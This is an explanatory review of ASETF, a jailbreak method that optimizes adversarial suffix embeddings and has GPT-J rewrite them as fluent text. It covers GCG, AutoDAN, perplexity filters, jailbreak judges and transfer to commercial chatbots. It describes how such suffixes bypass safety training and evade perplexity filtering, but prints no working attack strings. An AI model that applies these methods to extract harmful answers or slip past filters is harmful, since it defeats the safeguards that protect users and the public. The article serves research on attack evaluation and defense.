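# ASETF: turning continuous adversarial embeddings into fluent jailbreak suffixes

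## What problem was ASETF meant to solve?

ASETF, the Adversarial Suffix Embedding Translation Framework, is a method for testing whether a language model's safety training holds up under attack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *ASETF* as a less computationally intensive way to produce strings that, when added to the end of a harmful request, get the model to answer it. Earlier programs could write such strings, but they needed a great deal of computation, and the strings were unreadable, which made them easy to filter out.

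A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and less to other words. To generate text, the model draws a word from this distribution, adds it to the text and predicts again. A chatbot answers a question by continuing the text in this way.

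A language model predicts tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. It has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of tokens. Since a neural network computes with numbers, the model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding. Tokens with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together, as LMU's *Introduction to Large Language Models* explains. The table holds only one vector per token, so nearly all points in the space around those vectors don't correspond to any token. The model can still process any of these points, because everything after the lookup is arithmetic on vectors.

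Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, some of it objectionable. Before release, they train the models further to refuse harmful requests. They may train on unsafe requests paired with safe replies, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers the model toward replies that people prefer. This safety training doesn't remove the model's ability to answer harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. People wrote the first ones by hand. The best-known family, "Do Anything Now" or DAN, asks the model to play a character without restrictions. Someone has to invent each prompt, and a company can block the ones that circulate online.

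### How GCG finds a suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the work. Their attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient or GCG, leaves the harmful request as it stands and appends an adversarial suffix, a run of tokens that a program adjusts until the model complies. The program needs a target to aim at. A complete harmful answer would make a poor one, since a request has many possible answers and a suffix fitted to one of them would be useless for other requests. GCG aims at the first few words of the reply, an opening that agrees to the request and restates it. A model that has begun this way tends to carry on. If $x$ is the request, $s$ the suffix and $y$ the agreeable opening, the program looks for the $s$ that minimizes the loss

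$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y \mid x, s).$$

Tokens are discrete, with nothing between one and another, so the program cannot improve a suffix by small adjustments. Trying every suffix is infeasible because twenty positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allow more than $10^{89}$ combinations. Even trying every way to replace a single token would take 600,000 runs of the model for each step of the search.

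GCG uses the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the input changes, to choose which token swaps to test. One calculation estimates the effect of every possible swap at every position. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and swapping a token is a large one, so GCG uses them only to shortlist promising replacements. It picks from the shortlist at random to make some hundreds of candidate suffixes, each differing from the current one by one token. It then runs the model on all of them to get their true losses, keeps the best, and repeats the process.

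GCG tests hundreds of candidates in each of hundreds of rounds, which Wang and colleagues put at more than 100,000 model calls. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, count 513,000 calls for a suffix optimized on two models at once, and estimate that GCG needs five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on computer vision systems. When Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, generated twenty suffixes for each of 67 requests, it took 50 hours on one data-center GPU, or about 45 minutes per request. That is manageable for a tester with a handful of requests, but it is a real obstacle for anyone who wants thousands of attack examples to train a model against, which is one of the uses Wang and colleagues had in mind.

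The resulting suffixes are gibberish, typically scraps of words, code and punctuation run together. *A Closer Look at Adversarial Suffix Learning for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2025) attributes this to the loss, which has no term constraining fluency. The program keeps whichever swap lowers the loss most, so if a readable phrase happens to form, the next swap can break it up.

### Success rates, judges and transfer

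Papers on jailbreaks compare attacks by their attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked. Many take the requests from AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues built. On a sample of 100 requests, with a new suffix for each, GCG succeeded 99% of the time against Vicuna-7B, an open model that is easy to jailbreak, and 56% of the time against Meta's more resistant Llama-2-7B-Chat.

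A judge decides whether an attack worked. The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases, where any reply that contains none of them counts as a success, even if it is nonsense. A stricter judge is a classifier or a second language model that reads the reply. The choice of judge can greatly change the measured success rate. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG's success rate on one small model was 93.3% with the phrase list and 62.6% with GPT-4o as the judge.

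Language-model judges can also be unreliable. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked three of them against human votes on 596 replies and found that they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that leading judges do no better than chance, on average, on the unusual replies that attacks produce. Yet Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, measured 98.65% agreement between their judge and human raters. Reliability appears to depend heavily on the judge, the attack and the target model. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers used the same judge and requests.

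A suffix that works on a single request has limited value. A universal suffix is optimized to work on many different requests. Zou and colleagues optimized one on 25 requests and tested it on 100 new ones, where it succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 84% on Llama 2. A suffix optimized for one request can also happen to work on many others. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) took suffixes that GCG had optimized for one request each, tested them on 741 harmful instructions, and found that they varied widely in strength.

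GCG needs the target model's gradients, and therefore its weights, which is called the white-box setting. A commercial chatbot is a black box because outsiders can only send it text and read the reply. Attackers reach it by transfer, which means they optimize a suffix on a model whose weights they have, then use it unchanged on the chatbot. This worked surprisingly well in 2023. Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. Their success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2.

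GCG, the attack Wang and colleagues wanted to improve on, has been much less effective against newer models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG for a related task, hijacking AI agents through planted text. Suffixes optimized on a small Qwen model still worked to some extent on larger Qwen models but succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Access to a model's weights does not guarantee success either. In *AnchorRep* (2026), GCG run directly on Llama-3-8B succeeded on 5% of requests, compared with 77% for Mistral.

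### Perplexity and the filter

Gibberish is also easy for a machine to spot. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, so it can score how predictable a whole text is. Perplexity, the usual score, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. For a text of $t$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

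If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256. The perplexity is the fourth root of the inverse, 256, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If every token has a probability of 1/1000, the perplexity is 1000, however long the text.

Dividing by $t$ makes texts of different lengths comparable. Wang and colleagues leave this division out of their printed formula, which would give the four-token example a score of 256 and penalize texts for being long. This looks like a slip in notation. Jain and colleagues print the same undivided sum at one point, then divide by length when they define their filter.

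A perplexity filter computes this score for each incoming prompt and rejects the prompt if it exceeds a threshold. Alon and Kamfonas scored their GCG prompts with GPT-2, a small older model, and nearly 90% had perplexities above 1000. Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, so the filter would reject none of those requests without a suffix. They also tried scoring the prompt in short stretches, so that a long fluent opening couldn't mask a burst of gibberish.

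*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) points out that perplexity filtering should work only against prompts that people cannot read, and handwritten jailbreaks have about the same perplexity as ordinary text. Low perplexity became what *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) calls a "de facto constraint" for designers of automatic attacks.

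### Two attacks called AutoDAN

Jain and colleagues tried the natural fix, adding a fluency term to GCG's loss. As they raised the weight on low perplexity, the attack soon did worse than the request with no suffix. Swapping tokens in a string of fixed length is a bad way to write prose, since changing one early word can make everything after it incoherent.

In 2023, two groups developed other ways to get readable prompts, and both called their method AutoDAN. In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and recombines candidate solutions. AutoDAN (Liu) starts from a handwritten jailbreak prompt and has a language model reword it many times. It scores each version by how likely the target model is to begin its reply with the agreeable opening, the same quantity that GCG optimizes. It keeps the best versions and changes the rest by swapping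 sentences between them, rewording them again, and replacing some words with near-synonyms that scored well in other versions. The prompts stay readable because every change works with whole words or sentences, but the search needs a good handwritten prompt to start from.

AutoDAN (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) needs no such template. It writes text from left to right, one token at a time. For each new token it adds two scores: how much the token raises the chance of the agreeable opening, and how naturally it follows the text so far. The balance between the scores shifts automatically with the context. Many words would read naturally after "by", so the attack score has more influence there, whereas almost the only readable continuation of "by inject" is "ing", so the readability score determines the choice. In the paper's tests, these prompts passed perplexity filters and transferred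 to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 better than GCG's did. However, the method still searches over tokens, and it has to run the target model on a batch of candidates to choose each one.

### Attacks on the embeddings themselves

All of this computation is needed because the suffix must be made of tokens. An attacker who holds the weights can skip the lookup table and feed vectors directly to the model. Because a vector can move a tiny distance in any direction, the program can follow the gradient to adjust every position of the suffix at once, without scoring candidates. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) needed an average of 8.8 passes through Llama-2-7B-Chat to trigger the agreeable opening, and they succeeded for every AdvBench request they tried.

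Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, extended the attack to four open-weight models. Individual attacks succeeded on at least 99.4% of requests for each model. A request counted as broken if any reply during the optimization was a success, a generous rule that in one case raised the rate from 68.5% to 100%. The attacks took orders of magnitude less computation than token search. The researchers consider the attack a serious threat in its own right, because someone who wants harmful text from an open-weight model can run it at home.

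The vectors are useless against anyone else's chatbot. The optimization isn't restricted to the embeddings of real words, so it ends at points that correspond to no word, and an attacker has nothing to type into a system that accepts only text. Sending the vectors to a different model would not help either, because each model has its own embedding space.

Two earlier optimizers, PEZ and GBDA, already searched in a continuous space and then projected the result onto real tokens. Zou and colleagues compared both with GCG on individual AdvBench requests. PEZ succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna and GBDA 4%, and neither ever succeeded on Llama 2. Projection also does nothing to make the result readable.

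Wang and colleagues proposed using a trained language model instead. ASETF optimizes the suffix as vectors, then has this second model rewrite them as fluent text meant to affect the target model much as the vectors did. The attack would keep most of the speed of embedding search while producing text that a person could type and that would pass a perplexity filter. It can work only if some readable sentence is close enough to the optimized vectors, and nothing in the optimization of Schwinn and colleagues makes that likely.

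## How does ASETF turn optimized vectors into readable text?

ASETF exists in two versions that work differently. In the first, *From Noise to Clarity*, Wang, Li and colleagues (February 2024) ran GCG as usual, looked up the embeddings of the gibberish it produced, and had a translation model rewrite them as prose. This made the suffixes readable but saved no computation, because the method still relied on GCG's search. They listed this as a limitation and proposed optimizing continuous vectors instead. Wang and colleagues did so in the second version, from June 2024, which they presented that November at EMNLP, a major conference on language processing.

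In the first version, GCG's suffixes consist of real tokens, so their embeddings already have an exact translation, the original gibberish. A perfect translation model would return it unchanged. The actual model must have replaced many of the words, because prompts attacking Llama 2 had an average perplexity of 1513 with GCG's suffixes and 37 with the translated ones. Yet the success rate, as judged by GPT-3.5, fell only from 61% to 59%. Either the new words kept some of the original vectors' effect, or they worked for other reasons. The same question applies to the second version, although its vectors have no exact translation.

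### Stage one: optimizing the vectors

The attacker starts with a harmful request $x$ and, as in GCG, an agreeable opening $y$ as the target reply. Restating the request in that opening matters: in an example from the first version, with only "Sure" as the target, Llama 2 began with "Sure" and then refused. The suffix is a list of vectors $\Phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_m)$, one for each position. The program adjusts them to lower the cross-entropy loss

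$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\Phi) = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, \Phi, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the target reply, $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it, and $p$ is the probability that the target model assigns. This is GCG's loss with vectors in place of tokens. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Nothing in this loss keeps the vectors near real words. ASETF therefore adds a penalty, the maximum mean discrepancy or MMD, which measures how far apart two sets of vectors lie. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed it as a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. It relies on a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two vectors. ASETF uses the Gaussian kernel

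$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert a-b\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which equals 1 when $a$ and $b$ coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart. The width $\sigma$ sets how fast it falls. If $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are embeddings of real tokens from the target model, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(\phi_i,\phi_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(e_i,e_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(\phi_i,e_j).$$

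The first term is the average similarity among the suffix vectors, and the second is the average similarity among the real tokens. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. Strictly speaking, the formula estimates the squared MMD.

Suppose embeddings have one dimension, $\sigma$ is 1, and the only real tokens lie at 0 and 1. Suffix vectors at 0.2 and 0.9 have a similarity of 0.783 to each other, the tokens have a similarity of 0.607 to each other, and the four similarities between a suffix vector and a token average 0.842. The penalty is $0.783 + 0.607 - 2 \times 0.842$, or about −0.29. Suffix vectors at 5 and 6 have a similarity of 0.607 to each other but almost none to the tokens, so the penalty rises to about 1.21.

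The true squared MMD between two distributions can't be negative, but this estimate from samples can. Gretton and colleagues designed it to be unbiased, meaning right on average over many samples, so they left out the comparison of each vector with itself, which always equals 1 and would push the estimate up. When the two distributions are identical, the estimate averages zero, so it must sometimes fall below zero. In the example, the formula counts the near-perfect match between 0.9 and 1 across the sets but no perfect matches within them. Putting the self-comparisons back, and dividing by $m^2$ and $n^2$ to account for the extra terms, changes the estimate from −0.29 to about +0.01.

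A negative value is harmless in itself, since the program only uses the direction that lowers the penalty. But leaving out the self-comparisons shifts the lowest point slightly. Vectors exactly on the two tokens score −0.39, while vectors at −0.1 and 1.1 score −0.45, so the penalty favors a suffix that is a little too spread out. This matters less in longer suffixes. With twenty vectors, the omission changes the weight on the similarities within the suffix by only about 5%.

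Two other properties of the penalty probably matter more. First, it is nearly flat at long range. Vectors at 50 and 51 also score 1.21, so a suffix that has drifted far from the tokens gets almost no pull back toward them unless the kernel is wide enough. Second, the penalty compares whole sets, so it doesn't require any particular suffix vector to sit on a token. It can keep the suffix in the region where real words lie, but the translation model is still needed to turn the vectors into words.

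Equations 1 and 12 in the paper have the wrong sign for their stated aim. As printed, equation 1 selects the suffix that minimizes the probability of the target reply, which would be the suffix least likely to work. Minimizing the negative logarithm of that probability, as in the loss above, achieves the intended aim.

### Stage two: learning to read the vectors

The translation model is GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues train it to run an embedding table backward. They take two consecutive sentences from Wikipedia and give GPT-J the first in its own embeddings, as context. They give it the second as embeddings from the target model's table, and GPT-J has to write that sentence out in words. Nobody needs to label anything, since the original sentence is the right answer. The training minimizes

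$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(c_1,c_2)\in D}\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{i=1}^{\ell}L(s_i,o_i;\theta),$$

where $D$ is the set of sentence pairs, $c_1$ is the context, and $c_2$ is the sentence to recover, with $\ell$ tokens. $L$ is the cross-entropy between the true token $s_i$ and GPT-J's prediction $o_i$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights in training.

In an attack, the harmful request replaces the first sentence and the optimized vectors replace the second. GPT-J then writes a suffix that should follow naturally from the request and have embeddings close to the vectors.

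GPT-J can't take another model's embeddings directly as input, and they may have a different number of entries from its own. A linear mapping layer converts them from the target model's space to GPT-J's by multiplying each vector by a matrix and adding a constant. The paper's text describes this conversion in the wrong direction, but the matrix it defines has the right shape.

Without added noise, the training task would be too easy. Every vector from the target's table matches one token exactly, so a program could recover the sentence by looking up the nearest entry, with no knowledge of language. The vectors from stage one lie between entries, so in the second version Wang and colleagues add noise to the training vectors to teach GPT-J to choose a word when the vector is only roughly right. If several tokens are about equally close, GPT-J can use the preceding sentence to choose the one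 that reads best. Still, random noise is a poor imitation of stage one, where the program moves each vector in whatever direction most affects the target model. GPT-J's training includes no vectors optimized this way, and its loss does not measure whether the target model refuses or complies.

A single translation model can serve several targets. For each sentence pair, Wang and colleagues compute the loss with each target's embeddings and average the results. This avoids training a separate model for every target, and they hope it leads to text that works on all of them. Commercial chatbots can't be among these targets, so ASETF relies on transfer to reach them. The two models that the first version used together, Llama 2 and Vicuna 1.5, are closely related, since Vicuna 1.5 is a fine-tuned Llama 2.

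### What each part contributes

Wang and colleagues removed parts of ASETF one at a time to see which matter. In the first version of the paper, which had no MMD penalty, they tested the context sentence and also tried replacing GPT-J with the target model's own output layer, which normally turns the model's final calculations into tokens. In the second version, they tested the MMD penalty. A GPT judge determined success in the table.

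| Version and target | Variant | Perplexity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second, Llama 2 | Full method | 32.6 | 74% |
| Second, Llama 2 | No MMD penalty | 87.8 | 57% |
| First, Llama 2 | Full method | 36.6 | 59% |
| First, Llama 2 | No context | 74.6 | 49% |
| First, Llama 2 | Output layer instead of GPT-J | 83.1 | 28% |
| First, Vicuna | Full method | 46.2 | 73% |
| First, Vicuna | No context | 66.2 | 56% |
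| First, Vicuna | Output layer instead of GPT-J | 85.9 | 39% |

Removing the MMD penalty reduced both fluency and attack success, even though the program could then put the vectors wherever they worked best. This is probably because vectors far from the real tokens are unlike anything in GPT-J's training, so it generates worse text that preserves less of the vectors' effect.

Context mattered mainly for fluency. Without it, perplexity on Llama 2 doubled, while success fell by about a sixth. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in the second version. In the first version, the difference between the effects on fluency and success was smaller on Vicuna, at least according to the GPT judge. The simpler test, which looks for refusal phrases, showed success on Vicuna falling only from 92% to 90%.

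The output layer did worst. Wang and colleagues suggest that it can't decode raw word embeddings because it is built to process the results of the model's intermediate calculations. The result supports training a translation model, although it compares GPT-J with a tool that wasn't designed for this task.

The figures in the first version should be read with some caution. The full method's success rate on Vicuna is 67% in the main results but 73% in the ablation. GCG and ASETF also each have the same numbers in the table for suffixes optimized on one request as in the table for universal suffixes, even though the text describes the universal suffixes as less successful.

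### Does the text keep the vectors' effect?

Researchers have studied much the same problem with soft prompts, which are vectors optimized to make a model perform a task such as classifying reviews. ASETF's suffix is in effect a soft prompt whose task is to get a harmful request answered. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a translation that people can read and one that is faithful to the vectors, and proposes three measures of faithfulness: how close the text's embeddings are to the original vectors, how similar the model's outputs are, and how well each version performs the task.

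As evidence of the first kind, Wang and colleagues plot a set of embeddings before and after translation and describe them as remarkably consistent. The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces vectors with thousands of dimensions to two. It is designed to keep neighbors together, but it stretches dense groups and shrinks sparse ones, and the distances between groups may mean nothing. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that one can't reliably infer from such a plot how strongly the original data is clustered or how extreme its outliers are. Points that look close in the plot could be far apart in the model's embedding space, so distances measured in the full space would be much better evidence.

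Even if optimized vectors lie close to the embeddings of real tokens, the corresponding text might not have the same effect on the model. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) optimized soft prompts for five classification tasks while pulling the vectors toward the embeddings of an unrelated text. They used 62 such texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. They then converted each vector to its nearest token. On four of the five tasks, the resulting text shared at least 94% of its words with the unrelated text on average, yet accuracy fell by about 2% or less. One prompt sorted news articles by topic with 89% accuracy, although its nearest text was an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts.

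This can happen because infinitely many vectors share the same nearest token, and a deep network can respond very differently to two of them. The problem was worse in larger models. Keeping the prompt close to an unrelated text lowered accuracy by 1.2% on the smallest GPT-2 model but by only 0.2% on the largest. Accuracy fell by about 1.5% on average whether the text correctly described the task or was irrelevant to it.

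The result weakens the argument that ASETF's text must behave like the vectors because it lies near them. Khashabi and colleagues produced their misleading prompts with a penalty on distance from real token embeddings, and the MMD term is roughly the same kind of penalty. However, they deliberately searched for mismatches, so they showed that such prompts exist and are easy to find, but not how often they occur by accident. They also tested nearest-token lookup on GPT-2 models, and a trained translator that reads the whole suffix in context might do better.

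Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, had a model describe soft prompts from its own internal representations of them. The descriptions were often accurate, and they became more faithful as the prompts got better at their tasks. This is some evidence that soft prompts contain information about their tasks that can be put into words, even when the nearest tokens are misleading.

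Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, came closer to ASETF's design. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to turn soft prompts for ordinary language tasks into written instructions, then used those instructions as prompts on tasks held out from training. The translations were fluent, and 84% of them did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task. But they kept only about 32% of the soft prompts' performance. The average score for word overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.7 to 0.22.

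The translator may not have caused most of that loss. The original human-written instructions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks, so perhaps no ordinary description of a task can match what the vectors do. Kongsomjit and colleagues also trained their translator better than GPT-J was trained, using optimized vectors paired with text that described the same task. On the other hand, a jailbreak may be easier to preserve than the ability to perform a task, because it only has to make the model comply instead of refuse. The 32% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much of an attack's success would survive.

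Wang and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between relevance to the harmful request and fidelity to the vectors. In the cases they examined, attacks tended to fail when the translated text leaned toward the subject of the request, and the text became incoherent when it stayed too close to the vectors. The training has no separate terms for the two, so an attacker can't choose the balance between them. If attacks fail when relevance comes at the expense of fidelity, the vectors presumably contribute to the attacks' success. The context ablation complicates this reading, because removing the context, which draws the text toward the request, lowered the success rate.

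One example in the ASETF paper suggests that a suffix can also work through its ordinary meaning. The suffix resembles a quotation from a diary, and the researchers think the chatbots that answered took the request as part of a fictional scene. The same explanation would apply to a handwritten role-play jailbreak, which uses no optimized vectors. The chatbots in the example included ChatGPT and Gemini, which have their own embedding tables, so the suffix's closeness to vectors optimized on another model can't be the whole explanation.

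The most direct test would be to run the attack with the vectors themselves and compare its success rate with that of the translated text, but Wang and colleagues give no success rate for the untranslated vectors. Schwinn and colleagues succeeded on nearly every request with unconstrained vectors, though the MMD penalty could make ASETF's vectors weaker. The 74% success rate on Llama 2 could therefore be most of what the vectors achieved or well short of it, and GPT-J could have contributed some of it.

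## Does ASETF outperform GCG and other attacks?

In their own tests, Wang and colleagues found that ASETF succeeded more often than GCG and took less than half the time. They tested harmful requests from AdvBench on four open models of about 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and Vicuna. They judged each reply by checking it against the usual list of refusal phrases and by having GPT-3.5 label it safe or unsafe.

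ASETF succeeded on 74% of requests to Llama 2, compared with 67% for AutoDAN (Liu) and 61% for GCG, when each request got its own suffix and GPT-3.5 judged success. An attack took about 105 seconds with ASETF and 234 with GCG. If each method attacked all of AdvBench's roughly 500 requests, the 13-point lead over GCG is very unlikely to be chance. With 100 requests each, that lead would be borderline statistically significant, and the 7-point lead over AutoDAN (Liu) could easily be chance.

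In the first version of the paper, ASETF translated GCG's own suffixes and had no such lead. By the GPT judge's scores, it was 2 points behind GCG on Llama 2 and 4 points behind on Vicuna. GCG's figures for Llama 2 are the same in both versions, so the change there comes entirely from ASETF's higher score. The obvious explanation is that optimizing vectors directly finds stronger suffixes than GCG does.

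The first version also compared ASETF with three other automated attacks. MasterKey and GPTFuzzer generate variations on handwritten jailbreak templates, and GBRT optimizes a whole prompt with the help of a safety classifier. Their GPT-judged success rates on Llama 2 were between 39% and 45%. A set of twenty handwritten templates reached 51% without any optimization, only 8 points below ASETF's 59%. But ASETF's prompts were more varied, scoring 0.50 against the templates' 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many short word sequences the prompts share. Variety matters if the prompts are to serve as training data, since a model trained on twenty templates may learn to refuse only those.

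### What do the times include?

Wang and colleagues don't say what their times cover. They treat training the translation model as a separate step, so the 105 seconds probably exclude training. In the first version, they trained GPT-J on eight data-center GPUs, but didn't say for how long. If training took one day and each attack ran on a single GPU, ASETF, which saves 129 seconds per request, would need about 5,400 requests to make up for the training. That is more than ten times the size of AdvBench. On these assumptions, GCG would take less total GPU time for a few hundred requests, and ASETF would take less for many thousands.

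ASETF is also only a little over twice as fast as GCG, whereas Schwinn and colleagues reported speedups of orders of magnitude for embedding attacks. The MMD penalty may slow the optimization, and the translation takes some time, but the paper doesn't define its reported times, so we can't tell how much each step contributes to the 105 seconds.

GCG's 234 seconds is surprisingly short compared with the roughly 45 minutes Alon and Kamfonas needed. Wang and colleagues may have had faster hardware or stopped each search as soon as a suffix worked. Either way, the times in the ASETF paper are useful only for comparison with each other.

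### Universal suffixes and transfer

The results for universal suffixes are hard to trust. Some of the duplicated figures in the first version remain in the second, where GCG has the same GPT-judged success rates with universal suffixes as with a new suffix for each request. Real results are unlikely to match so exactly, and Zou and colleagues' own rates for the two kinds of suffix were far apart on Llama 2. A copying error seems the most likely explanation, so we can't tell from the tables whether ASETF's universal suffixes are better than GCG's.

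The transfer results don't have this problem. Wang and colleagues used suffixes unchanged on three open models for which they had not optimized them.

| Target model | GCG | ASETF |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 36% | 59% |
| Llama-2-13B | 17% | 32% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 28% | 39% |

ASETF did better on all three, but two of them, Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B, are larger versions of models that Wang and colleagues attacked directly. ChatGLM3 comes from a different family, so it is the better test of transfer, and ASETF's lead was smallest there.

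For closed chatbots, Wang and colleagues show only a handful of prompts that worked on ChatGPT, Gemini and PaLM, an earlier Google model. These show that ASETF's suffixes could work on these systems in 2024, but not how often, because the paper reports no success rates for them.

Later measurements of GCG suggest that transfer has become much harder. In *A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that two versions of GCG worked well on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 70B. They suggest that developers may have trained the newer models against such suffixes. GCG suffixes also rarely transferred to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the 2026 tests on AI agents. If the newer models have learned to recognize gibberish, a fluent suffix might do better, but Wang and colleagues' 2024 tests can't show whether it does.

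### Does the judge measure success?

Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the request and the reply and asked it to assess the reply's "potential harm or offensiveness". They told it to count a reply as unsafe if any part was harmful, but didn't ask it to check whether the reply answered the request. An attack could therefore count as a success if the target model responded to a request for instructions with a lurid story that contained no instructions.

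This matters for ASETF because its suffixes often read like a line from a diary, a news report or a story, and several of the sample replies are narrative too. Some requests are for a story, such as a fake news item, so a narrative reply can be what the attacker wanted. But it may be worthless if the request was for practical steps.

Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT to measure whether a reply is useful to the attacker. A language model first decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. After converting both ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

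$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. They compared this and other judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On the same scale, the refusal-phrase list overestimated success by an average of 0.48, and a GPT-4 judge that rated harmfulness overestimated it by 0.21. StrongREJECT was off by only 0.01. Part of the reason is that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, so a model may stop refusing and still give a vague or incoherent answer.

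However, ASETF's judge prompt did fairly well when Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested it in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, so the judge may not be too generous. They ran GCG on all 520 AdvBench requests for two models, and one of them labeled the 1,040 replies by hand. GCG's success rate on Llama 2 was 4.2% by the human labels and 4.4% by the ASETF prompt. On Llama 3, the rates were 5.0% and 5.2%. They match this closely partly by luck, because the judge missed 10 of the 48 successes and wrongly counted 12 failures as successes, but the errors were small in both directions.

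The test is limited evidence about ASETF. Wan and colleagues gave the prompt to GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-3.5. The replies were mostly easy to judge, and all eight judges in the study agreed that 918 of the 1,040 attacks had failed. Wan and colleagues didn't test the prompt on ASETF's replies, where a judge would more often have to decide whether a story counts as an answer.

There is some evidence that judges do worse on such replies. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on 330 human-labeled replies, none of them outright refusals. One judge gives a single overall verdict, as ASETF's does. It agreed with the labels 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the replies it counted as successes were labeled as successes. StrongREJECT agreed 93% of the time.

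A generous judge would inflate the scores of every attack, which need not affect their order. For the judge to create ASETF's lead, it would have to be more generous to ASETF than to GCG. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a formula for the success rate that a judge reports:

$$r = T\alpha + F(1-\alpha).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the true success rate, $T$ is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes, and $F$ is the share of failures that it also counts as successes. Suppose ASETF and GCG each truly succeed half the time and the judge counts every real success. To produce rates of 74% for ASETF and 61% for GCG, it would have to count 48% of ASETF's failures as successes but only 22% of GCG's.

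That is a big difference, and the first version shows little evidence of one. On Llama 2, about 90% of replies to each attack contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-3.5 judged only about 60% harmful. Both attacks therefore produced many replies that neither refused nor seemed harmful. The choice of judge probably explains some of the 74%, but it is less likely to explain the whole lead over GCG.

### Do the baseline results hold up?

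Other researchers have run GCG and AutoDAN (Liu) on Llama 2 with much less success than Wang and colleagues report. Nguyen and colleagues tested both attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. They judged the replies with a phrase list and with a stricter judge, the Qwen3 language model with StrongREJECT's instructions. Li, Wang and Mao (2025) ran the same two attacks on 200 requests in *LARGO*, which presents a later method that also optimizes vectors and then has a language model put them into words. They judged the replies with a phrase list and also required each reply to contain words from the request.

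| Test on Llama 2 | Judge | GCG | AutoDAN (Liu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Refusal phrases | 90% | 88% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | 61% | 67% |
| Li and colleagues | Refusal phrases and topic words | 39% | 18% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Refusal phrases | 34% | 4% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions | 18% | 0% |
| Wan and colleagues | Human | 4.2% | Not tested |

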